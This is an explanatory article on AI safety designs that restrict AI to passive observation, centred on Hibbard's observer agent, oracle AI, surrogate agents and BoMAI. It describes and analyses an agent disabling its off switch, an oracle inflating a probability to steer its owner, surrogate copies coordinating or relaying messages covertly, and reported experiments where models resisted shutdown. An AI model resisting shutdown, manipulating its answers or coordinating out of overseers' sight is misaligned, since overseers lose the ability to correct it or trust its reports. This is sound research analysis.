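# Safety of AI agents restricted to passive observation

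## What does it mean for an AI to observe without acting?

In research on AI safety, an observer is an AI system that learns from a record of events and reports what it has learned, but takes no other action. Its proponents hope to get forecasts, explanations and scientific theories from a very capable machine without giving it the means to pursue goals in the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined one version of this idea, an "oracle AI" that only answers questions. *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (Hibbard, 2012) proposed another, an observer that watches people talk with separate, weaker AI systems and then provides a model of what it has seen. Both proposals respond to a worry about machines that do act.

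### The parts of an agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" for anything that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. A robot that fetches coffee is an agent in this sense. Its observations are the images from its camera, and its actions include turning a wheel and closing its gripper. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes at each moment.

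Hibbard formalizes this using notation from Hutter's mathematical theory of universal AI. At each time step t, the agent sends an action aₜ to the environment and receives an observation oₜ. The interaction history h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) is the ordered record of these actions and observations. An environment model is a program that gives the probability of observing o after history h and action a, written ρ(o | ha). For example, it might give a 95% chance that the robot will next see a full cup if it pays at the counter now. A utility function u gives every history a score between 0 and 1. In the robot example, the score is 1 at the step when coffee reaches the desk and 0 at every other step.

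Two lines then determine what the agent does:

v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

The first equation sets the value of a history equal to its own score plus γ times the value of the best action available from there, where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second sets the value of an action equal to an average over everything the agent might observe next, weighted by the environment model. The policy picks the action with the highest value. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the same cycle in five steps: observe, build a model, forecast the effects of possible actions, choose an action by the utility of its consequences, and carry it out.

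### Why an agent might guard its off switch

Neither line contains a term for survival. But suppose the robot has an off switch with a 10% chance of being pressed on the way to the café, and the robot can spend one step disabling it first. Going straight to the café succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Disabling the switch removes the risk of a press but adds a one-step delay, so with γ at 0.99 its value is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. (Both figures omit the discount for the trip itself, which is the same either way.) The policy therefore disables the switch, and would do so whenever the chance of a press exceeded 1%.

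Disabling the switch is an instrumental action, a step an agent takes to help achieve some other goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats Stuart Russell's short version of this reasoning, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The reasoning also applies to resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argues that a chess robot should try to get more resources, copies of itself and better algorithms if they would improve its chess. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", but Hibbard prefers "unintended instrumental actions", arguing that the utility function already contains all of the agent's motivation.

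*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalized the point into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because those goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom deliberately chose dull final goals as examples. An agent that cares only about calculating the digits of pi could use unlimited computing hardware. Human beings might threaten such an agent, and they are certainly physical resources it could use. Even the goal of making 32 paperclips doesn't by itself limit how much an agent would use. After making the last one, it could keep spending resources to check the count, as long as nothing else it could do was worth more.

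"The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows that a robot's willingness to let a human switch it off depends largely on whether it is uncertain about its objective. The robot in the game aims to serve a human's utility, which it does not know exactly. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. If the robot gives the plan a 70% chance of being worth +1 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −1, acting at once is worth 0.4 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.7, because a rational human stops the plan exactly when it would do harm, so the robot leaves the switch alone. The result weakens as the human's judgement gets worse, as when a driverless car's only passenger is a toddler, and a robot that is certain of its objective gains nothing by waiting.

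Philosophers have also criticized the argument. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and from the far stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. A companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), applies the same reasoning to off switches. Even if staying on serves one of an agent's goals, it doesn't follow that an agent with many goals will try to stay on.

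The companion paper also reviews the experimental evidence, which is mixed. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models how to shut themselves down eliminated the behaviour. Nothing catastrophic was at stake in the task, so it is weak evidence about situations with catastrophic stakes.

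In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but also shows that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing its final goals. The claim is therefore of little use for predicting what most agents will do, but more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

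The coffee robot falls into the trap because its utility function contains only one goal. Thorstad's objection is strong for agents with richer goals. It is less reassuring to someone who has built a powerful agent and cannot tell in advance how rich its goals are. That person has a reason to look for a design in which the richness of the goals matters less.

Removing action seems to produce such a design. The problem in the robot's calculation came from maximizing over actions. Without that step and the utility function, only a history and a program that fits it remain. Bengio concludes in the blog post *AI Scientists* that if an AI can be useful without acting autonomously in the world, its builders can have the benefits without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. But people have to get something out of the machine, and any output can have effects.

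### Degrees of passivity

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the term "affordances" for the extent of a system's possible actions, and thus its ability to bring about outcomes. Their extreme example is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has zero affordances and so cannot act on the world at all. An observer with no output is in the same position. Because it communicates nothing, it cannot influence people through what it communicates, and nobody learns anything from it.

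Hibbard's observer watches for a period that its designers set and then delivers its environment model in one final report. This already gives it influence, possibly a great deal, because people will act on an accurate model of the world. But with only one report, it can't try out a message, watch how people react and then try another.

A system that answers questions can influence people and get feedback on the effects. Each new question carries some information about how people took the last answer, and the exchange may go on for years. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI on an isolated computer still has some ways to affect the world, because it interacts with its human operators. If an operator keeps asking what to do next to reach a goal, follows each answer and types in the result, the answers amount to a policy that the operator carries out. Bengio's blog post therefore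 splits the job between two neural networks. It reserves the name "AI Scientist" for the one that only generates theories, and calls the one that answers questions an "AI Agent", because people can use its answers to plan and act.

Choosing which data to collect can involve more action than any other arrangement, including talking to people. Bengio likens the safest kind of system to a theorist in pure physics who does no experiments and works from other people's measurements. He groups "experimentalists" with "executives", among the systems that act in the world. How much a system acts depends largely on what it can choose. Picking the next book from a digital library changes almost nothing outside the machine, but choosing the next drug to try on patients, or releasing a rumour to measure how it spreads, is fully an action, even if the only purpose is to learn. The chess robot's reasoning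 also applies to a system that chooses its experiments to learn as much as possible, because more instruments, computing power and time would all help it.

### Oracle AI and the text channel

Question-answering has the longest literature of these arrangements. In a 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom defined an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. Hibbard described an oracle as a general AI with a restricted ability to act, whereas the observer he proposed uses only one specific capability, learning a model. The difference matters because an oracle may be a complete agent, with goals, whose actions are merely restricted. Much of the 2012 paper therefore concerns how to control an oracle by physically limiting what it can reach and by placing conditions on its motivation. They concluded that an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted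 AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

Arbital's entry explains why restricting an agent's outputs may achieve so little. Suppose the builders take an ordinary agent, one that runs all five steps of the loop, and disconnect everything except a text window. The agent still runs the whole loop, with text as its motor channel, as wheels were for the robot. It outputs whatever it expects to lead to the highest utility, and its readers are one more part of the environment to optimise. The builders think the loop is broken because they treat the agent's text as mere suggestion.

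The coffee robot has now lost its wheels, and its owner asks it how likely the café is to be open. The robot's environment model puts the probability at 60%. If the robot answers 60%, the owner makes the trip half the time and so gets coffee with probability 0.3. If it answers 95%, the owner always makes the trip and gets coffee with probability 0.6. A system that chooses its answer to maximize the chance of coffee will therefore answer 95%, while one that simply reports its model's estimate will answer 60%. Nobody could tell the two systems apart by inspecting the channel, because the screen, the cable and the range of permitted answers are identical. The goal that produced the false answer, getting the owner coffee, was benign.

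If the channel is the wrong place to intervene, it may be better to change the rule for choosing outputs. Arbital describes a planning oracle that ranks plans by how well they would turn out if people carried them out. In symbols, it maximises E[U | do(π₀), HumansObeyPlan], the expected utility of issuing plan π₀ given that people follow it, whereas an ordinary agent would maximise E[U | do(π₀)]. The oracle's ranking ignores the chance that people will obey, so making a plan more persuasive doesn't raise its score. A plan can still score well only because U is flawed.

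Designers could go further and build a system that computes probabilities and never searches for a best action. Arbital raises the possibility that such a system could not decide which thought to think next, and would end up "safe but useless, much like a rock". The development of language models has weakened this worry, since they became very capable while remaining, as Tarsney notes, not particularly agentic on their own, although developers readily build agents out of them. The Arbital entry also describes a hypothetical failure that is harder to dismiss, in which a system that learns to imitate people may have to imitate their planning as well, and so bring back the dangers that its designers meant to leave out. More recent work tries to deal with this during training. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that earlier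 oracle research sought to contain a finished superintelligence. They hope instead to train a predictor, which they call "Scientist AI", so that it never develops preferences about the effects of its answers.

Two questions recur in the work on observers. The first is whether a system can learn enough by watching to be worth building. The coffee robot learns what a lift button does by pressing it, but an observer must wait for someone else to press it, and may then wrongly conclude that the button brought the lift when something else did. The second is whether anything in the observer's design, training or interactions with people pushes it to do more than report.

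## How does Hibbard's observing agent learn a model of the world?

Hibbard designed his observer to avoid a circular problem. He argues that a powerful AI acting in the world needs to share human values, because otherwise it may treat people as threats or raw material. People cannot write their values down accurately, so the machine will have to learn them, and learning them accurately requires a powerful AI. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard calls this "a chicken-and-egg problem for safe AI".

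The claim that people can't write down their values comes from a survey of psychology by Muehlhauser and Helm. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) retells one of the experiments they reviewed. Researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which they preferred, then handed over the chosen photograph or, sometimes, secretly the other one. Many of the men explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. Hibbard expects machines to do better by learning people's values from their behaviour. Similarly, translation systems that learned statistically from large samples of text had already done better than systems that applied linguists' rules.

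A machine could learn people's values, however, without caring about them. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, made this point in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). Hibbard had argued that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser generally agreed, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". Hibbard's book makes a similar point about people with antisocial personality disorder, who know social norms but often use them to predict and manipulate others.

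In the design that Hibbard presented in December 2012, a machine first learns while it has no goals that the knowledge could serve. Its designers then use what it has learned to give goals to a later machine. Much of what worried Muehlhauser, how to turn a model of people's values into a goal worth having, remains a problem for the later machine.

### Dividing the agent in two

The environment model that the observer reports includes a model of each person's values. An acting agent derives its utility function from the report and only then begins to choose actions. This breaks the circle if a machine can be very good at learning without being dangerous. Hibbard's case that it can starts from the equations of a complete agent:

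λ(h₀) = argmax over q in Q of P(h₀ | q) φ(q)

ρ(h) = P(h | λ(h₀))

ρ(o | ha) = ρ(hao) / Σₒ′ ρ(hao′)

v(h) = u(h) + γ maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(hao)

π(h) = argmax over a in A of v(ha)

The top line is the learning rule, which picks one program, λ(h₀), from a set Q of candidates as the model of everything in the recorded history h₀. ("Argmax" means the candidate that gives the highest value.) The two lines that begin with ρ turn the chosen program into forecasts. Suppose the program gives a probability of 0.06 to the history so far followed by the sight of an open café, and 0.04 to the same history followed by a closed one. The forecast chance of finding the café open is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04), or 60%. The last three lines, in which A is the set of possible actions, are the calculation that led the coffee robot to disable its off switch.

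Hibbard defines the observer by the learning rule alone, leaving out forecasting and the choice of actions. The rule still maximizes a quantity, but by choosing among programs that might explain a finished record, not among actions. Hibbard's proof that the observer will only report depends on this difference. The observer is supposed to learn how the world responds to actions, so the record must include them, and separate surrogate agents supply them.

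### The learning rule

Each program q in the set Q is a string of bits in some programming language. It takes actions as input and produces observations as output, and it may use random numbers to do so. P(h₀ | q) is the probability that q would produce exactly the observations in the record if someone fed it the actions in the record. The prior φ(q) is the probability that q is the right model before any evidence comes in, and Hibbard sets it at 4^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of the program in bits. (The letter φ comes from the book. The 2012 papers use ρ both for this prior and for the environment model.)

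The product of the two comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(q | h₀) = P(h₀ | q) φ(q) / P(h₀)

The left side is the probability of the program given the record, which the observer needs to compare across programs. P(h₀) is the same for every program, so dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged. The observer can then rank programs by the score P(h₀ | q) φ(q), which multiplies the program's fit to the record by a penalty for length. Each extra bit divides the prior by four, so it raises the score only if it makes the record more than four times as probable.

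The prior uses powers of four so that the probabilities add up to 1. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so giving each a prior of 4^(−n) gives them a total of 2^(−n), and the sum over all lengths is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. If each string had a prior of 2^(−n) instead, the strings of every length would total 1 and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Hibbard's book avoids this by using a language in which no program is the beginning of another, which excludes enough strings for the simpler prior 2^(−|q|) to work.

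Favouring short programs is a version of Occam's razor, and Hibbard regards the search for them as how an agent learns scientific laws. A program that lists the Moon's position night by night grows with every night it covers, whereas one that contains the law of gravitation needs to include it only once and can also use it for the tides.

### A record of three observations

Hibbard illustrates the rule with a very small world where the possible actions are a and b and the possible observations are 0 and 1. The record is (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1): someone did a and saw 1, did a again and saw 0, then did b and saw 1. One candidate program ignores the actions and produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. This "80% program" produces the record with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The actions contribute no factors because the program has to account only for the observations.

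A lookup table that contains the sequence 1, 0, 1 produces the record with probability 1. It fits the record better than the 80% program does, but if it is longer, its prior is lower. The table below gives the 80% program's score divided by the lookup table's score. The 80% program scores higher wherever this ratio is above 1.

| Extra length of the lookup table | Prior falls fourfold per bit (2012 papers) | Prior falls twofold per bit (book) |
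|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 0.128 × 4 = 0.51 | 0.128 × 2 = 0.26 |
| 2 bits | 0.128 × 16 = 2.05 | 0.128 × 4 = 0.51 |
| 3 bits | 0.128 × 64 = 8.19 | 0.128 × 8 = 1.02 |

With so short a record, the outcome depends on a single bit of program length and on Hibbard's choice of prior. More data makes it much less sensitive to these details. Suppose ten more observations arrive and eight of them are 1s. The 80% program's probability is multiplied by 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. A plain lookup table needs at least ten more bits to hold the new observations, which divides its prior by at least 4¹⁰, about a million. Together, these changes favour the 80% program by a further factor of at least 7,000.

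The book adds a candidate with two hidden states, in which the chance of each observation depends on the current state as well as the action. Two paths through the states could have produced the record, with probabilities 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024 and 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the program gives the record a probability of 0.224. That is 1.75 times the 80% program's figure, but under either prior, a single extra bit of program length reduces the prior probability by a larger factor. A program that has to specify two states and the transitions between them is almost certainly longer, so it scores lower until a longer record shows that the hidden state matters. Nobody observes a person's values directly, so a machine meant to learn them would have to represent them in hidden states of this kind, and would need a record rich enough to outweigh the longer program's lower prior.

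### One program or all of them

Hutter's universal AI, which he named AIXI, learns in a different way. It uses programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and retains every program that reproduces the record exactly. The probability of a history is then

ρ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over every q that outputs the observations in h when given the actions in h

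Its forecasts are averages over all these programs, weighted toward the shorter ones. Hibbard's book traces the idea to Occam's preference for the simplest explanation and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation consistent with the observations. Hibbard's own rule follows only Occam's principle.

Dropping Epicurus's principle has a drawback, which the three-observation record shows. Under the 2012 prior, a mixture of only the 80% program and the lookup table would give the 80% program 67% of the weight if the lookup table is two bits longer, and 34% if it is one bit longer. The mixture's forecasts would shift between these cases, but both programs would still affect them. Hibbard's rule relies completely on the 80% program in the first case and completely on the lookup table in the second.

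The book gives a version of the mixture for Hibbard's kind of program, which sums P(h | q) φ(q) over all such programs. A computer can't finish this sum because there are infinitely many programs, but it can approximate the answer to any desired accuracy in finite time. For the observer, Hibbard instead chose the single best program, which a computer can find exactly.

### Why the search comes to an end

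The proof compares the best program's score with that of a lookup table. For any finite record, some lookup table reproduces it with certainty. If that table is n bits long, its score is 1 × 4^(−n), so the best program must score at least 4^(−n).

Any program longer than n bits has a prior of at most 4^(−(n+1)). Since P(h₀ | q) cannot be more than 1, the program's score is also at most 4^(−(n+1)), which is lower than the lookup table's. The highest-scoring program must therefore have n bits or fewer. There are only 2^(n+1) − 2 such programs (two of one bit, four of two bits and so on), so a computer can calculate the score of each one and report the highest.

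The last step works only because Hibbard restricts which programs are allowed. Limiting the programs' length would not be enough to make Hutter's version work. Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will ever stop, so a search might find one that reproduces the record while a shorter one is still running, with no way to tell whether the shorter one would eventually reproduce it too. Hibbard's programs have a fixed amount of memory. In the book's version, they also use no recursive functions and set the number of times each loop will repeat before the loop begins. He defends the restriction by arguing that a finite program can model a finite world, and he cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold no more than 10¹²⁰ bits of information.

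But a finite search can still be far too large to run. A lookup table for 400 yes-or-no observations needs at least 400 bits, and there are more than 10¹²⁰ programs of up to that length, which is more than Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in the universe. A single photograph usually contains far more than 400 bits, and Hibbard's observer would need a record of a whole society. The book says that the search time grows exponentially with the length of the record and that the procedure "is not practical for learning environment models".

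The proof shows that the learning rule is computable in principle, unlike AIXI. It doesn't show that a practical approximation would find a good model, or would share whatever safety properties the exact rule has. Hibbard's main suggestion for narrowing the search is to add built-in functions for known physical, biological, economic and social processes to the programming language. A program's length would include its calls to these functions but not the functions' definitions, so programs that used existing science would be shorter and rank higher. In *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser, Hibbard concedes that the book's discussion of computing techniques "is not very deep".

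### Is the most probable program the true one?

Even if some program of Hibbard's kind generates everything the observer records, the learning rule may pick a different one. The true program might by chance produce an unusual record that another program fits better, and this error can make forecasts worse. Or a shorter program might make exactly the same predictions, in which case the rule will always choose it over the true one, with no harm to forecasts.

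The prior in Hibbard's book limits how often the learning rule can prefer a longer program q′ to the true program q. For a given sequence of actions, the probabilities that q′ assigns to all possible observation sequences add up to 1. The rule in effect multiplies these probabilities by φ(q′)/φ(q) before comparing them with those from q, so they then add up to φ(q′)/φ(q). The observation sequences for which the rule prefers q′ therefore have a combined probability, under q, of at most φ(q′)/φ(q). With the book's prior, the rule prefers a given program ten bits longer than q with probability at most 1/1,024, however long the observation sequence is.

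The bound doesn't protect against shorter competing programs, because the ratio is then above 1. Only data can eliminate those. Hibbard shows that if two programs differ in how often some pattern of actions and observations occurs in the long run, the chance of picking the wrong one shrinks towards zero as the record grows. The result applies to programs that eventually settle into one set of states and keep returning to all of them. It also weights every possible sequence of actions equally, as if the actions were chosen at random.

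Neither condition describes a society very well. People don't act at random, and many of the most important events happen only once. Later in the book, Hibbard also concedes that a true model of a more elaborate agent and its environment would have more states than there are Planck times (the shortest unit of time in physics) in a trillion years, so any convergence on the truth would be too slow to matter. The theorems help check that the rule isn't systematically biased in simple worlds, but they are weak evidence that an observer would get human values right.

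### History and reception

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) already contained this learning rule before Hibbard proposed the observing agent, along with the three-observation example and a prior of 2^(−|q|). The learner in that paper acts from the start. A "training utility function" guides its actions until its model is good enough, and it then switches to a mature utility function that its designers have defined in terms of the model. Such a learner would act in the world before it knew anything about human values. In 2012, Hibbard changed the design so that the learner could not act until it had finished learning.

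He presented the result in two papers at AGI-12, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Oxford that December. Both call the observer π6 and define it by the same equation. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* uses the observer's report to give an acting agent its values, while *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* uses it to build a simulated world for testing proposed AI designs. The book, first published in 2014, renames the observer π_model. It also describes a three-stage version that keeps the observing stage the same but has designers force certain actions on the acting agent, such as improvements to itself, so that it can learn their effects before it is free to choose.

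The Singularity Institute awarded *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* its Turing Prize, which marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. According to *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (Hobson, 2012), the prize was for work that raises awareness of the dangers of AI and makes technical progress on them. The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) cites both conference papers. It lists oracle AI among the most promising medium-term approaches and value learning among the most promising long-term ones, which is roughly the order of Hibbard's two stages.

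At least some of the later technical criticism concerns Hibbard's acting agent, not the observer's learning rule. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) examines his argument that an agent won't deceive itself about the world if its utility function depends on a learned model. The paper gives an example of a utility function, defined on states of the world, that rewards an agent for deceiving itself. Hibbard replied privately that his utility functions were different in spirit.

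*"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019) is a short article that compares the prize-winning paper, which Hibbard thought had been "largely forgotten", with a new book by Stuart Russell. Russell proposed machines that begin uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour, and Hibbard saw this agreement with the paper as "a form of vindication".

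The comparison is fair on most points but too favorable to Hibbard's agent on one. Russell advises that a machine should always give some probability to every logically possible preference, and Hibbard answers that his agent does this "using Bayesian logic". The prior gives every program some probability, but the learning rule then keeps only one, so the only uncertainty left is whatever that program contains. If it gives a high probability to a mistaken account of what people want, the observer's report will include none of the rival programs that gave that account a low probability. An acting agent built on the report could then be too sure of its objective, whereas the robot in the off-switch game had a reason to wait for a human decision because it was uncertain about its objective.

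## Who acts in the observer's place, and is that safe?

Hibbard's observer is not allowed to act, but its report can be badly wrong if nobody in the record takes a particular action. Suppose that in his small world of two actions, a and b, everyone did a and nobody did b. Two programs that agree about a but disagree about b fit that record equally well. The observer will report the shorter one, however wrong it is about b. It could test the two programs only by doing b and looking at the result, so Hibbard has other AI systems act while the observer watches.

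### One surrogate for each person

The 2012 paper describes these surrogate agents in two sentences, as numerous "safe, human-level" systems that are independent of the observer and of one another, and whose actions include talking with people. In the book, Hibbard adds that the designers list the people to be modelled and give each of them one surrogate. It communicates with that person in words and images, and talks with no other person or surrogate. The observer records all of these conversations and also watches people interact with each other and with the physical things around them. The surrogates are no longer needed once the observer has delivered its report, because the acting agent does not use them.

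Suppose a surrogate suggests to a nurse that she apply for a better job. In Hibbard's notation, the suggestion is an action aₜ, and what the nurse then says and does is part of the observation oₜ. Other surrogates may make the same suggestion to a teacher or advise someone to stay in their current job. With enough people, the record will include a wide range of things an AI might say and people's reactions to them, although the observer said none of those things. But surrogates only converse, so the record won't include what happens when an AI runs a factory. To learn the effects of most physical actions, the observer has to watch people, whose reasons for acting can distort the apparent effects.

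### The company that talks with everyone

Hibbard's case that surrogates are safe rests on a comparison with an imaginary company, Omniscience. The company gives everyone an electronic companion, perhaps in a phone or jewellery, that orders food, makes calls, plays chess and chats. All the companions connect to one central AI, which can therefore combine information about each customer into a model of society that covers friendships, business relations and who influences whom. The AI can predict which ideas will spread by word of mouth and how best to promote them, including public policies that favour Omniscience.

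Nobody at Omniscience can understand this model of billions of relationships. Hibbard contrasts it with the model in Google's 2014 self-driving car, which covered streets, cyclists and traffic signals, a small part of what any passenger knew. Engineers could therefore write the car's cautious responses by hand. The chief executive can't do the same for Omniscience's model, and so gives up and tells the AI to maximize profits. The AI will then do harm whenever it can work out how to escape the legal consequences.

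A surrogate, by contrast, talks with only one person. Hibbard argues that it therefore won't develop a model of human society and can't pose the threat that the Omniscience AI does. In effect, the design separates two of that AI's abilities by giving the model of society to an observer that can't talk to anyone and leaving conversation to surrogates that lack the model.

### Does isolation make the surrogates safe?

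Isolation stops a surrogate from seeing where a rumour goes, except through what its own person reports back. The Omniscience AI could start a rumour with one customer, follow it from companion to companion and improve the wording for the next attempt.

The premise that a surrogate has no model of society is much weaker. A system must learn to converse at a human level from something, and Hibbard's own example of progress in language, IBM's quiz-playing system Watson, learned from large text databases. Modern language models learn a good deal about society from text. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested how well two commercial models, given only a few examples, could predict how Europeans would answer new questions. The better model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an error of 0.033, meaning that moving about 3% of its predicted answers to other options would have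 matched the real distribution. Isolation would stop a surrogate based on such a model from learning who influences whom in a particular town, but the surrogate would already know a lot about what people think.

Surrogates are also unlikely to be as independent as the argument requires. Developing a separate AI for every person would be extremely expensive, so a practical version would probably run many copies of one model. The copies would share their training, and presumably their opinions and bad habits. Suppose 200 million surrogates each shift one voter's chance of supporting a candidate by one percentage point. If each surrogate pushes in a random direction, the effects nearly cancel, and the typical net shift is about 140 votes. If they all push the same way because they share a bias, the shift is two million votes. This could happen without any surrogate planning it or communicating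 with another.

The evidence that copies would share biases is indirect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model people's answers to more than 500 questions and told it to respond as each person. The resulting "digital twins" varied less than the people did, and on average they were only slightly more accurate than the same model with no personal information. So even with a detailed description of one person, the underlying model still strongly influenced the responses. But imitating someone is a different task from advising them, and a surrogate that had talked with one person for years might differ more from its copies.

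Copies that did have goals could also coordinate without communicating directly. Each could expect the others to reason as it does, and act as part of a group it had never contacted. Copies could also pass messages slowly through the people they talk with, since someone could repeat a phrase planted by one surrogate to a friend, who could then repeat it to another surrogate.

Whether surrogates would have such goals depends on how their designers build them, which Hibbard doesn't fully specify. He gives each surrogate a person and a means of communication but no utility function, and his proof that the observer takes no unintended actions doesn't cover the surrogates. The 2012 paper simply stipulates that they are safe. Yet each surrogate regularly exchanges text with someone who may come to trust it. A defender of the design could reply that the original problem concerned very powerful AI,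 and that a human-level agent with one acquaintance can do about as much harm as a confidence trickster. That reply is fair for one surrogate, but much less so for 200 million copies of it.

The surrogates therefore also need to be aligned, but to a lower standard than the acting agent, which has to weigh everyone's values. A surrogate only has to be honest with one person and not harm them. Designers could reduce the surrogates' shared error by using several different models, but models trained on similar text may still have similar biases.

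### Surveillance and opting out

Taking Omniscience apart does not reduce the data it collects. The observer still needs everyone's conversations, along with records of how people treat each other and what they do with the things around them. Hibbard calls the observer and the acting agent "very intrusive", and concedes that the design doesn't match his somewhat libertarian instincts. But he finds it difficult to imagine basing an AI on human values without intruding. His safeguards are openness about the system's purpose and a contract in which people agree to be modelled in exchange for the acting agent taking their values into account. He also expected companions much like those of Omniscience within about 15 years, so he thought surveillance on this scale was "probably coming in any case".

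For people who object, he describes two levels of opting out:

| Choice | Talks with a surrogate | Observer watches | Values count in the acting agent's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opt out, level 1 | No | Yes | Yes, perhaps less accurately |
| Opt out, level 2 | No | Only incidentally, as when talking with someone it is watching | No |

At Level 1, people avoid the conversations but are still under surveillance. At Level 2, they regain most of their privacy but lose any direct influence over a system that may come to run much of the world. Hibbard says that their only protection would be compassion in other people's values. Because refusing consent means losing the equivalent of a vote, that consent is hard to call free.

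The table lacks an option, such as a questionnaire, for people who want their values to count without being watched. Even if people describe their own values badly, as Hibbard would object, a poor description would surely serve them better than none. Level 2 would also bias the model. The people who chose it would presumably value privacy more than most, so leaving them out would make the model underestimate how much people mind surveillance.

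The observer's passivity does not stop people from misusing the record. Whoever controls the record has all the data the Omniscience AI learned from, and could use it to train a system that acts. Hibbard expects the temptation to misuse AI to be enormous, and his main remedy is to make its design and management public. Publishing the record, unlike publishing the design, would violate privacy.

### Letting a human explore

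People could also do the acting themselves. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that leaves exploration, or trying things to see what happens, to a human mentor. BoMAI isn't an observer, because it acts most of the time. But a human mentor presumably wouldn't try something catastrophic just to gain information, as a machine exploring on its own might.

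BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward. BoMAI tries to maximize only the current episode's reward, which is already fixed by the time BoMAI can affect anything outside the room, so gaining power there would not increase it.

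Before each episode, BoMAI calculates how much it expects to learn if the mentor chooses all the actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act for that episode. When BoMAI acts itself, it finds the most probable model of the world, much as Hibbard's observer does, and follows the plan that earns the most reward according to that model.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of BoMAI's probabilities of calling the mentor have a finite expected sum. BoMAI therefore calls the mentor less and less, because it starts with finite uncertainty and has a limited amount to learn. They also prove that its forecasts of what follows the mentor's actions converge to the truth, and that its reward in each episode eventually at least matches what the mentor would earn, to within any chosen margin. These results assume that the true world and the mentor's true way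 of choosing actions are both among the possibilities BoMAI considers from the start. One of its candidate programs must then simulate the whole world, so Cohen and colleagues describe the algorithm as "not remotely tractable".

The safety theorem needs a further assumption. BoMAI might come to believe that its reward depends on events after the door opens, such as someone tampering with the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with it, that belief fits all the evidence. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize models for the memory they use during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with such a dependence needs more memory than the true model, because it has to track the outside world as well as the room. They prove that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only models without the dependence approaches 1. The proof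 doesn't say how long this takes, and it assumes that the room doesn't leak and that nobody tampers with the computer. The theorem also doesn't protect the operator, because BoMAI earns its reward by being convincing, whether or not it is right.

The result about forecasts is the useful one for designing an observer, but it covers only what the mentor does. If a prudent mentor never does b, BoMAI may learn as little about b as Hibbard's observer did in the small world. Surrogates might produce a wider range of statements, but partly because they would be less careful than a person.

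### Letting a human demonstrate

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a machine that imitates a human demonstrator and asks for help when it is unsure. The imitator starts with a set of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. It considers a model only if the model's probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all more probable models. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.

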